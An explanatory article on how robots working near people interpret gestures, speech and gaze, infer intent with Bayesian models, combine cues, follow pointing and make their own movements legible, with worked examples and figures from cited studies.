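# How robots working near people read intent, obey stop signals and ask when unsure

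## What does a robot have to understand about the people near it?

Human–robot interaction is the part of robotics concerned with machines that work in the same space as people. For decades, industrial robots worked behind fences and rarely had to interpret what a nearby person wanted. Robots now share benches with factory workers, fetch things in homes and drive on public roads. People direct them much as they direct each other, with speech, pointing, glances and raised hands. A robot therefore has to work out what people want from behaviour that is often unclear, and it has to stop when told to, even if it has misunderstood everything else.

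A single camera frame of a gesture could fit several intentions. For example, a worker on a factory floor might raise an open palm beside a robot arm that is moving parts from a tray to a fixture. She may want the arm to stop at once, or to wait a moment while she straightens a part. She may also be saying hello to a colleague on the far side, or reaching for a shelf with her hand open.

A robot can't rely on a catalogue of gestures alone, because the same gesture can have several meanings. In *RobotEQ-Video* (2026), a test set for socially aware robots, an open hand can mean handing something over, showing that the hands are empty, blocking someone's approach or calming someone down. The meaning can also depend on the height of the hand. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) collected the gestures that pedestrians make to cars, and there a hand raised overhead means "stop",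 while a hand at head level means thanks or a greeting. Some trades have their own codes. In the first-responder signals of *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a fist at head level means "freeze". But the robot in *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) has a fixed rule that an open hand means "wait" and a closed hand means "follow", so it would probably follow a firefighter who signalled it to freeze.

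The meaning of a gesture also depends on where it is made. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) lists how a machine should respond to the same open palm in eight settings. It should halt immediately if the gesture is made within reach of a robot arm on an automatic cycle. It doesn't need to do anything in a living room where someone is resting nearby. If it has no information about the place, it should check before deciding. These answers are a consensus among a handful of researchers, not a record of what workers meant, but they show why a robot can't give the palm one fixed meaning.

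### Intent, signals and cues

*Intent* is what a person wants done or is about to do, as distinct from the words or movements that show it. Researchers use the term more loosely. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) reports that they use "intention" and "goal" to mean anything from a team's strategy to a choice of object to a preference.

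When a worker raises her palm to halt a robot arm, she is giving a *signal*, a word or gesture meant to tell the robot something. If she raises the same palm to reach for a shelf, the movement is a *cue*, behaviour that reveals her intent but isn't addressed to the robot. Gaze is usually a cue. So is the stage an assembly has reached, on the broad view of *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* (2025), which counts physical, physiological and contextual cues. It is easy to mistake a cue for a signal. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) cites traffic research that found some pedestrians' hand movements are not intentional gestures to the vehicle.

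An instruction is *ambiguous* when the words, gestures and scene fit more than one intent. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) uses household instructions to distinguish ambiguity from vagueness and uncertainty. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table must be. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" leaves the robot uncertain if it can't see under the table. The remedies differ because the robot can move and look for the toy car, but looking at the apples won't reveal which one the speaker had in mind.

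### What she wants, what she will do, whom she means

A robot beside a worker has to work out what she wants, what she will do next, and whether she is addressing it. It can get any one of these right and still get the others wrong.

Hoffman and colleagues illustrate wants with a person who places car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command to weld or wait until the parts are in position. It would do better to work out which stage of the assembly the team has reached and prepare for it. People's wants come at several levels of detail, such as sharing the turns equally, attaching the red leg to the table, or putting a tool down at the top left. In the palm scene, "stop" and "wait" express different wants. Both call for a halt, but after "wait" the worker expects the arm to start again without any extra steps.

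Predicting a worker's next movement is a narrower task than understanding what she wants. A robot that forecasts the path of her hand towards the shelf can keep clear of it without knowing what she is fetching, and Hoffman and colleagues note that robots steering around people in shared spaces mostly work this way. A robot may also correctly infer that she wants the part it is holding but still let go too soon. *GIVE* (2026), which adds gesture reading to a learned robot controller, cites this as a reason for reading what a gesture means as well as where it points. People also adapt to the robot. A worker who has learned that the arm slows down near her may start reaching across its path, so earlier predictions of where her hand will be no longer hold.

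A robot also has to work out whether a person is speaking to it or to someone else, such as a colleague. Researchers call the problem of working out whom an utterance is for *addressee detection*. In settings with people and a machine, they often reduce it to a binary choice between speech to the system and speech to another person, according to *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026). The problem is hard even for the best models, which are right for only 55–56% of utterances in the recorded conversations in *BEARING* (2026), where always answering "the group" is right for 47.2%.

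Knowing which way a speaker is facing can help a model tell whom they are addressing, but it can also mislead the model. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) tested this in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, using synthetic conversations between two people and a software agent in a virtual room. They wrote ambiguous lines, fixed in advance whom each line was for, and told the models in text which way the speaker faced. When the speaker faced the intended listener, this information raised one model's accuracy from 56.0% to 99.5%. When the speaker faced the other party, the same model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 9.2%. The two models that could handle clearly addressed lines followed the facing cue on 85–94% of the conflicting turns, and a third model answered 61.9% of the lines that were plainly for the other person. These were mid-sized open models and the researchers planted the conflicts,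 so the figures measure how heavily the models rely on facing, not how often a real robot would err. A worker could create the same kind of conflict by holding up a palm to stop a robot arm while watching a part slide off the bench.

People partly make up for what robots don't understand by changing their own behavior. *Everything Counts* (2025) transcribes conversations in which two people standing with a robot lower their voices and turn away from it when they talk to each other, so that it won't answer. A worker holding a part next to a running machine may not have attention to spare for that.

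### Where in the machine a misreading starts

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a present-day learned robot into perception, a "brain" and an action module. A robot near people also needs a safety controller. An error in any of these four parts can make the robot respond wrongly to a raised palm.

*Perception* identifies hands, objects and their positions from camera images and other sensor readings. The gripper may block the camera's view of a person's palm, or the software may register an arm and miss the hand. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that perception errors are the largest source of physical failure in several systems. It cites one that succeeded 65.0% of the time with a simulator's full information and 22.5% with colour images alone.

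The next layer decides what to do, and it comes in two main forms. One is a *planner*, often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It might output "pause" or "hand over the part", and other software carries that out. At this stage, the robot can misinterpret a palm it has seen correctly, or take "that one" to mean the wrong part. A well-formed command can still be wrong. In a test that Qin and colleagues describe, with more than a hundred robot tools, software agents almost always called a tool correctly but chose the right tool far less often.

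The other form is a *vision-language-action (VLA) policy*, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

where Iₜ stands for the current images, ℓₜ for the instruction, qₜ for the robot's own joint state, and Aₜ for a short run of future movements, or *chunk*. The policy π gives the probability of each possible chunk. The formula has no separate place for the worker. Her palm enters only as pixels in Iₜ, while the instruction still reads "move the parts to the fixture". And most of these policies, as Kadam and Parsa note, use only the current moment. That is awkward, because Mahdi and colleagues found that hand position alone confuses "stop" with a greeting and that movement helps to separate them. A wave frozen in one frame is a raised palm.

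Many robots combine the two forms, with a slow model above a fast one. This adds another possible failure, since the policy below may not follow the planner even when the planner gets the meaning right. *GIVE* has a VLM read the gesture and pass written guidance down to the policy, but only after the hand has held its pose for one second. That delay is sensible for a handover but would be far too long for a stop signal.

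*Motion control* converts the chosen movements into motor commands. Misunderstandings at this stage are about timing, because a correct reading can arrive late. Kadam and Parsa list an end-to-end delay of about 250 milliseconds for Google's Gemini Robotics, whose large model runs in the cloud. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time. In some designs, the robot also continues the current chunk of movements while the model computes the next one.

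The *safety controller* is a separate, certified part of the robot that can slow or stop it whatever the main software decides. It triggers a *protective stop* automatically, for example when a person comes too close, and carries out an *emergency stop* when a person uses a dedicated device such as a red button. It does not interpret hand gestures, so the worker's gesture has no effect on it if she is outside the monitored zone. If she reaches through the zone for the shelf, the arm halts even though she didn't ask it to. Some robots add software checks between the planner and the hardware. Qin and colleagues report that one of these, RoboGuard, cut the success rate of attacks meant to make a robot misbehave from 92.3% to 2.3%. But such checks test whether a plan breaks a rule, so they can pass a safe plan to fetch the wrong thing.

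### Five ways to get it wrong

A *missed stop* is a case in which a person signalled stop and the robot carried on. A *false stop* is a halt that nobody wanted. A *clarifying question* is one the robot asks to settle which intent the person has before it acts, and it counts as an error when the answer was already plain or made no difference. With the worker and the arm, the errors would play out like this:

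| Error | In the palm scene | Physical consequence | Where it tends to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop | The robot takes "stop" for a greeting | The gripper strikes her hand or pins it against the fixture | Perception, planner or VLA policy; motion control if the halt comes late |
| False stop | She reaches for the shelf and the arm halts | A part hangs half inserted, and she has to free it by hand | Perception, planner or VLA policy; safety controller |
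| Right action on the wrong object | She wants the loose part held; the arm clamps its neighbour | The loose part slides off the bench | Perception, planner or VLA policy |
| Action nobody asked for | The robot takes the palm for a request to hand over the part | The gripper opens and the part lands on her foot | Planner or VLA policy |
| Needless question | She waves to a colleague and the robot asks whether to stop | She looks away from the moving arm to answer | Planner |

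A false stop is usually harmless for a factory arm but riskier for a self-driving car with another car close behind.

### Literal obedience and overconfident guessing

Some of these errors happen because a robot does what the words say and misses what the person wanted. Sun and colleagues discuss the instruction "clear the table" when one apple on it is whole and another is cut. The planning system they describe puts the whole apple in the cabinet and asks for more information about the cut one. A literal robot would clear the table by putting both in the cabinet, where the cut apple would rot.

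An overconfident robot goes beyond the words of a request but settles on one reading when the evidence supports several. *HEIR* (2026) reports a case in which a participant asked a real robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water stood on the same table. Without gaze information, the system could not determine which object the participant meant, and the robot grasped the wrong one anyway. It lacked *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The same problem appears with gestures, where four of the five older models that Kim and colleagues tested almost never chose the option to check first.

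Teaching a robot to read more into an instruction will save some apples, but it will also make the robot confidently fetch the wrong thing more often. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes that the robot display the object or path it has inferred in the person's view of the room, so the person can correct it before anything moves. This could help with tasks that can wait, and it would have worked in the glasses case. In the case of the worker's palm, there may be no time for a correction because the arm is already moving. A robot that follows a literal rule will halt whenever she reaches for the shelf and lose a few seconds of production, but one that wrongly guesses she means "hello" may injure her hand.

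## How does a robot infer what a person wants or will do next?

A robot is less likely to guess wrongly if it considers several possible goals and gives each a probability. As the person moves, the robot raises the probability of the goals that fit her movements and lowers the others. This approach came to robotics from cognitive science. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand each other by assuming that others act more or less rationally and reasoning back from the action to the goal. Their model could infer the goal of a figure in a simple animated world and predict what the figure would do when its surroundings changed. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), they called this way of reasoning "inverse planning", the reverse of ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and finds the actions.

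*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applies a related model to robots that move among pedestrians. The method learns from past behaviour which features of a place people tend to avoid walking through. Because it learns these preferences rather than fixed routes, it can still predict where people will walk after somebody moves the furniture, or in a building where nobody has recorded any walks.

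### Three steps of a reaching hand

The calculation needs a list of goals, a *prior* (the probability of each goal before the person moves) and a model of how people act when they have a given goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(goal | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | goal) × … × P(aₙ | goal)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the observed actions, and the sign ∝ means that the robot scales the results so that they add up to 1. The usual model of action assumes that people mostly, though not always, do what serves their goal:

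P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) measure the value of a walking person's actions by distance, so a step straight towards the goal has the highest value and a detour has less. The number β, traditionally called the *rationality coefficient*, sets how strongly value governs the person's behaviour. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to take any available action, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to take the one with the highest value.

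Suppose a worker's hand starts midway between a part and a tool, and at each step it can move towards one or the other. With the designer's chosen β, a step towards the part has a probability of 2/3 if she wants the part and 1/3 if she wants the tool. The robot starts with equal priors for the two goals. The odds that she wants the part are 2 to 1 after one step towards it, 4 to 1 after two, and 8 to 1 after three, which is a probability of 8/9.

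| Probability of "part" | Before moving | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Equal priors, β doubled | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Prior of 0.20 for the part | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Doubling β turns the factor of 2 into a factor of 4. The hand moves the same way in the second row, but the robot is much surer because the designer assumed that people reach more directly. In the third row, the worker normally needs the tool at this stage of the assembly, so the same movement leaves considerable doubt.

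### When the true goal is missing from the list

Now suppose she instead wants her coffee mug, which stands just behind the part and isn't on the robot's list of goals. Her hand takes the same three steps, so the robot again gives the part a probability of 0.89. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, which leaves none for a goal that isn't listed.

The robot can be just as confident when her movement fits every listed goal badly. Suppose her hand can go in ten directions, and it goes in one that has a probability of 0.02 if she wants the part and 0.01 if she wants the tool. Neither goal explains the movement well, but Bayes' rule only compares the goals with one another. The ratio is still 2, so three such steps again give a probability of 0.89 that she wants the part. Scaling the results to sum to 1 hides how small the original probabilities were, which was the sign that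 the model didn't fit.

Fisac and colleagues address this by treating β as unknown and estimating it from the person's movements. They call it *model confidence* because a person who walks around a spill is acting rationally, but the robot's model doesn't include the spill. If she keeps doing things that are unlikely under the model, the robot shifts its belief towards low values of β, and its forecast of where she will be spreads out. The robot can estimate β alone or together with her goal.

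Suppose the robot in the example considers two values of β, the original one and zero, and starts with equal belief in both. At zero, each of the ten directions has a probability of 0.1. After the three odd steps, the robot puts more than 99% of its belief on β = 0, and the probability of "part" drops from 0.89 back to 0.50, which is a much better answer. Estimating β doesn't help with the mug behind the part, because her hand looks the same moving straight towards either one. The robot will predict the path of her hand correctly for most of the way and still be wrong about what she wants. Estimating β is therefore more useful to a robot that has to keep clear of her than to one that has to hand her something.

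Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk in a simulation where a small quadcopter had to cross the same space. Its planner rejected any point on a path where the forecast chance of a collision exceeded 1%. They compared the adaptive robot with one whose confidence in its model was fixed high (β = 10) and one whose confidence was fixed very low (β = 0.05).

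- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person, and both took longer to arrive.
- When people visited two known goals and then went somewhere that wasn't on the list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot arrived several seconds sooner.

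The adaptive robot was safe without being slow, though slowness is the usual worry about cautious robots. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers added the quadcopter to the walks afterwards, so none of the 16 people could react to it. The model also assumes that people never react. The team did fly a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### What later work has changed

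Some researchers have extended the idea to other safety methods and other machines. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) revises the robot's safety guarantee as it moves, so that it guards against a wider range of human actions when confidence falls. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies confidence estimates to cars, where a forecast can fail just as a neighbouring car begins to change lanes. (Its β runs the other way, so a large value means low confidence.)

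Computing speed was a more practical obstacle, because earlier real-time systems handled two people at most and their robots had to move slowly while the computer worked. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulation draws a goal and a β from the robot's current beliefs, then uses them to project the person's walk. A ten-step forecast for one person takes about 8 milliseconds, compared with 229 milliseconds for compiled code on an ordinary processor. The paper's headline 300-fold speed-up is measured against uncompiled code. These delays matter because a walker and a robot heading towards each other can get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second.

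Lu and colleagues then drove a real robot around a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people in it. With several people present, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. The researchers dealt with this by assuming that someone standing still won't set off at high speed, though a startled person might well do so. They also saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed. People often changed their paths because of the robot, so the assumption that Fisac and colleagues made in 2018 is still a problem.

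People also change their minds. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving the person a fixed probability κ of keeping her current goal from one update to the next. If κ is 0.9 and there are two goals, the 0.89 probability for the part falls to 0.81 before the next observation, so the robot never becomes too sure of one goal to switch to the other. The robot in the paper presses together parts that a person has lined up. It tracks which parts she is working on and whether she wants to take hold of the arm and guide it. It keeps checking the second inference and goes back to working by itself if that inference was wrong.

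A robot can also use its own actions to learn about a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot chooses its action so that the person's next move will best distinguish between their possible goals. For example, a robot arm could wait where the worker can freely reach for either a part or a tool, then see which one she reaches for. So far, the method requires someone to specify in advance how a person would act under each goal, and it assumes that the goal doesn't change.

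### Combining speech, gaze, posture and motion

A hand's path reveals little when the hand has barely moved, so many systems add other cues. Gaze can show where a person is about to act before they reach. *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses head direction as a stand-in for gaze and measures the angle between that direction and each object. It also uses the hand's motion and its orientation, since people turn their hands to suit the object they are about to grip. According to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a network that combines these three cues was 85% more accurate than the best single cue and took 2.69 milliseconds per prediction.

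The simplest way to combine cues is to multiply them. Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, trained separate classifiers for speech, gestures, gaze and the objects in the scene, each of which gives a probability for every possible intent. Their system then calculates

P(intent | all cues) ∝ P(intent | speech) × P(intent | gesture) × P(intent | gaze) × P(intent | objects)

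If speech and gaze each give the part a probability of 0.8 and the tool 0.2, multiplying them gives the part 0.94, whereas an average could not exceed 0.8. If speech gives the part 0.8 but gaze gives the tool 0.6, multiplying gives the part 0.73. The robot therefore becomes more certain when the cues agree and less certain when they conflict, as it should. In a kitchen task with a robot arm, the combined system was more accurate and less uncertain than any single classifier. However, the training data were limited, and all the reaching gestures came from one person.

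Multiplication is only correct if the cues are independent once the person's intent is fixed, and often they aren't. Suppose a noise makes a worker look round towards the part, turning her eyes, head and shoulders together. If the robot treats gaze, head direction and posture as separate cues, each giving a 0.8 probability that she wants the part, it will calculate a combined probability of 0.98. But all three cues come from one movement, so the probability should be 0.8 at most. Counting the same evidence more than once commonly makes robots overconfident, and adding more sensors can make the problem worse.

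Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, present a model for combining classifiers that learns from labelled examples how strongly their outputs are correlated. The stronger the correlation, the less combining the outputs should reduce the robot's uncertainty, and at a correlation of 1 it shouldn't reduce it at all. Combining highly correlated classifiers can still help, because the model also learns each one's typical errors and corrects for them.

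A second weakness of multiplying is that one cue with a very low probability can outweigh the others. Suppose gaze and hand motion each give the part a probability of 0.9, but the speech recogniser mishears a word over machine noise and gives it 0.01. The product gives the part only 0.45. *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) presents a method that addresses this by learning from past interactions how far to trust each cue. One standard way to weight cues by trust is to raise each cue's probabilities to a power. If the robot takes the square root of the speech probabilities because its microphone is unreliable, the part's probability rises to 0.89. The same weighting would also weaken a correct "no, not that one", so the weights need to reflect how reliable each cue is where the robot is working.

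### A factory test with four slots

Many systems use neural networks that learn directly from examples which movements go with which intent, instead of reasoning through an explicit model of goals. They need fewer assumptions about human behaviour, but they need enough data. Mavsar, Simonič and Ude (2025), in *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks*, built one such system for a real car-starter production cell. A worker and a robot arm both pick up copper rings and insert them into a casting model with four slots. If they head for the same slot, they get in each other's way.

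A camera above the cell tracks the tip of the worker's index finger in three dimensions, and the network updates its probabilities for the four slots 15 times a second. The researchers recorded 215 movements and created more training examples by varying them slightly. From the first 40% of a movement, the best network predicted the right slot about 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 92% at 70% of the movement and nearly 100% at the end.

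If a reach takes one second, only 0.3 seconds remain when the prediction reaches 92% accuracy. That can be enough here, because the robot only has to choose another slot. If the worker seems to be heading for the arm's slot or the one next to it, the arm switches to the slot farthest away, so confusing neighbouring slots often does no harm. The system acts on whichever slot is most likely, even if it is barely ahead of the next. This would be too risky for a handover, but here the worst result is an unnecessary change of slot. A separate rule slows the arm as the worker's hand comes near, whatever the network predicts.

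The accuracy figures are probably somewhat higher than the system would achieve in real work. People made smooth, deliberate movements to a slot, so the recordings contain few if any of the hesitations and changes of mind that a long shift would bring. The researchers also split the recordings at random, so the network may have trained on the same people it was tested on. In the live trial the robot avoided the worker's slot and slowed down near her hand, but Mavsar and colleagues give no measured gain in speed or safety. They say that the robot must know all the possible goals in advance and that the arm can block the camera's view of the hand. If the worker reached past the slots to pick up a dropped ring, the network would still have to divide its probability among the four slots, as the Bayesian robot did with the mug.

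### What the reviews find untested

*A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* suggests that such limits are typical. Models trained on one task or a small group of users often fail with other products or workers. Datasets are small, many methods are too slow to be useful for prediction, and the lack of standard tests makes it hard to compare the accuracy of different systems. The review describes one assembly system that recognised parts with a mean average precision of 96.89% but identified the worker's action correctly only 40% of the time, because many of the actions look alike. Another system predicts where a worker will reach from the brain's response to a flickering light, but the worker has to look at the spot for two seconds and could pick up the part in that time.

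In *Integrating intention-based systems in human-robot interaction*, Zhang and Doyle (2023) looked for evidence on workers' trust in systems that infer people's intentions. They reviewed 59 studies they found in late 2022 and concluded that trust "is not well studied". The studies were also small. Of the 35 that proposed a new sensor or algorithm, only four reported more than 15 participants, and 13 didn't say how many took part.

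In the user study by Huang and colleagues, people rated the robot that checked its own inferences above the alternatives for trust and for how well it matched their intentions. But they answered the survey straight after the experiment, and a factory would need to know how workers feel about a robot that has misread them several times in a month. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) argues that trust depends on how a robot handles uncertainty and errors as well as on whether it completes the task, and it treats misread intent as a normal part of working with robots. If that is right, a manager can't tell from accuracy figures like the 92% in the copper-ring cell whether people will want to work next to the robot. Too much trust would also be a problem, since a worker who expects the arm to anticipate her may stop watching it.

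### Movement that lets people read the robot

The worker also has to work out what the arm is about to do. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) credits Anca Dragan and colleagues with distinguishing *predictable* movement from *legible* movement. A predictable movement is the one somebody would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, usually the shortest path. A legible movement lets somebody who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. When two objects lie side by side, a straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way it could be heading for either. An arm that swings out early to one side takes a longer path but shows sooner which object it is reaching for.

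Dragan's group modelled the human observer with Bayes' rule, so the robot can calculate how its own movement will look to her. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the resulting score as

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose an observer's probability for the true goal is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 at three moments of a straight reach, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 at the same moments of a curved one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach scores 0.60 and the curved one 0.86.

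Legible movement seems to help people. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites an experiment in which people and robots worked together more fluidly with legible movement than with predictable movement, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites others in which it improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. But legible movement is exaggerated, and a worker who already knows which part the arm is fetching may find a wide swing surprising. The swing may also bring the arm closer to her. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore recommends that a robot move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that it give way or ask for clarification when movement alone can't resolve the uncertainty.

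## Can robots tell what a gesture means?

Before a robot can weigh a gesture against speech or gaze, it has to find the gesture in a stream of camera images. It usually does this in four steps:

1. It finds the person or the hand in the image and draws a box around it.
2. It estimates the positions of the joints, such as the wrist, knuckles and fingertips, which together form a simple skeleton. Some systems skip this step and work directly from the image.
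3. It classifies the pose, or the movement over several frames, as one of the gestures it knows.
4. It rejects hand movements that aren't gestures at all.

Gesture classifiers are either static or dynamic, and *FR-GESTURE* compares the two. A static classifier works from one image, so it is fast but can't detect movement. A dynamic classifier works from a sequence of images and needs more computing power. The difference matters for stop signals. *Robust Dynamic Gesture Recognition at Ultra-Long Distances* (2024) describes a person who tells a robot to go back by sweeping an open palm forwards and backwards, which the robot may confuse with a motionless "stop". Many dynamic classifiers work on clips that contain exactly one gesture, but a robot beside a worker gets a continuous stream of images and has to find where each gesture begins and ends.

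The rejection step is easy to neglect. Like the Bayesian robot with the mug, a classifier without a "none of these" option has to match a worker scratching her ear to one of the gestures it knows. *FR-GESTURE* compares eight datasets for guiding mobile robots by gesture and lists a no-gesture class for only one of them.

Even a good classifier can cause many false stops, because workers make far more other hand movements than stop signals. Suppose a worker signals "stop" five times in a shift and makes 10,000 other hand movements in view of the camera. A classifier that catches 98% of stop signals but mistakes 1% of the other movements for "stop" would cause 100 false stops. The robot could avoid many of these errors by waiting until it has classified ten frames in a row as "stop", but at 30 frames per second this would delay every real stop by a third of a second.

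### Why accuracy falls in a workplace

Researchers often test classifiers on images in which a person shows one clear gesture to a nearby camera. Some of these images are already cropped to the hand, so the classifier doesn't have to find it. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026), a study of robots that search for objects, used a common skeleton tracker that found the person in 92.6% of the images, and reported pointing accuracy only for those. If a classifier correctly reads the gestures of 98% of the people such a tracker finds, it correctly reads those of only about 91% of all the people in front of the camera.

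Gestures are also harder to recognise from far away. A palm is about 10 centimetres wide. In a camera image 640 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, it spans about 46 pixels at one metre, 7 pixels at seven metres and 2 pixels at 25 metres. Fingers are much thinner, so a fist and an open palm become hard to tell apart as distance grows. According to *Ultra-Range Gesture Recognition using a Web-Camera in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), earlier camera-based work had reported a range of at most seven metres. Later systems, such as the one in *Dynamic Gesture Recognition in Ultra-Range Distance for Effective Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), recognise a handful of gestures from up to 28 metres away.

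Gloves change the colour and outline of a hand, and a tool or part can hide the fingers. *FR-GESTURE* is a dataset of people recorded at one to seven metres in three places, with some blurred and partly hidden images deliberately kept in. Only seven people took part, though one of the dataset's two tests uses people the classifier has never seen. In *A review on deep learning for vision-based hand detection, hand segmentation, and gesture recognition*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2026) found that systems often generalise poorly from one dataset to another, and that researchers seldom study scenes with several people, which are normal on a factory floor.

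### Following a pointing finger

A robot that recognises pointing still has to work out what the person is pointing at. It can treat the gesture as a ray that starts at the eye and passes through the hand, because people often line up a fingertip with their target. Or it can extend the line of the arm or the finger. The rays can end at different objects, and small errors in angle grow with distance:

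shift of the target = distance × tan(angular error)

A 10-degree error in direction shifts the apparent position of an object two metres away by about 0.35 metres (2 × tan 10°). On a crowded workbench, that could be two or three parts away.

Real errors are larger. He and colleagues compared several rays on a public dataset of people pointing at objects and describing them. The last column of the table below converts each ray's average error into a shift at two metres.

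| Line used for pointing | Average error | Shift at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 24.4° | 91 cm |
| Nose to wrist | 23.2° | 86 cm |
| Elbow to wrist | 20.2° | 74 cm |
| Shoulder to wrist | 17.0° | 61 cm |
| Cone around the average of several lines | 14.4° | 51 cm |

The rays end at the wrist because trackers often lose the fingers when a hand moves or something covers it. This may have made the eye ray less accurate, since people sight along the fingertip. No single ray was best for every target. The elbow ray was often the most accurate for low objects but tended to overshoot high ones. The cone did better by averaging the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow, and it widens when they point in different directions. But with an average error of half a metre, a robot usually needs words as well.

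### Joining pointing with words

For each object, He and colleagues multiply a probability from the gesture by one from the words, much as Trick and colleagues did with speech and gaze. An object that lies θ degrees off the centre of the cone gets a gesture score of

exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the score falls as the angle grows. Suppose σ is 15 degrees and a person says "the red cup" while pointing towards a box and two red cups:

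| Object | Angle from the cone's centre | Gesture score | Word score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0° | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First red cup | 5° | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second red cup | 30° | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The gesture alone makes the box slightly more likely than the cups, and the words fit the cups equally well. Together they identify the first cup. The robot then uses a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden, to decide whether to move, look again or report that it has found the object.

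In simulated grid worlds, the robot found the right object in 89% of trials with both words and pointing, 71% with words only, 62% with pointing only and 48% with no instruction. Wrong input was worse than none, with success falling to 17% with a wrong gesture, 9% with wrong words and 2% when the words and gesture conflicted. A rough calculation from these rates suggests that a robot relying on pointing alone has to read it correctly about 70% of the time to do better than one that ignores it.

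Like other methods that multiply cues, this one treats the words and the gesture as independent evidence. The team ran it on a four-legged Spot robot, which looked at five objects, three of them identical red cups. Words and pointing together reduced the robot's uncertainty by 61%, compared with 41% for pointing alone and 34% for words alone. This was a small demonstration, and the success rates all come from simulation.

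*GIVE* takes a different approach and draws the gesture onto the camera image before a VLA policy sees it. A hand tracker marks the joints, and the system extends the index finger into a visible ray that ends at

base of finger + K × (fingertip − base of finger)

where K is a fixed number. A VLM also adds a written description of what the person is doing and what the robot should do next. The description says "target object" rather than "peach", because the VLM might name the wrong fruit, and because a name wouldn't help with two identical ones.

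The researchers tested this with a robot that had to pick up whichever of several objects a person pointed at, then place it in the person's open hand. Each version had 30 attempts:

| Version | Moved to the right object | Grasped it | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA policy alone | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| With hand skeleton drawn in | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| With skeleton and ray | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| With skeleton, ray and written description | 26 | 24 | 24 |

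The ray mainly helped the robot find the object, and the description helped it detect that the person was ready to take the object. The rise from 0 to 24 handovers overstates how much better the robot interpreted pointing, because the original policy rarely had anything to hand over. The rise from 14 to 26 correct choices is a fairer measure.

*GIVE* doesn't account for depth because it draws the ray on a flat image. When the hand is twice as far from the camera, the finger and the ray are both half as long in the image, and the ray may end between two objects. The method is also slow. Besides the one-second wait for a steady hand, the VLM takes about 4.7 seconds to write its description at the start of each phase, and the policy takes another 3.4 seconds to compute a run of movements.

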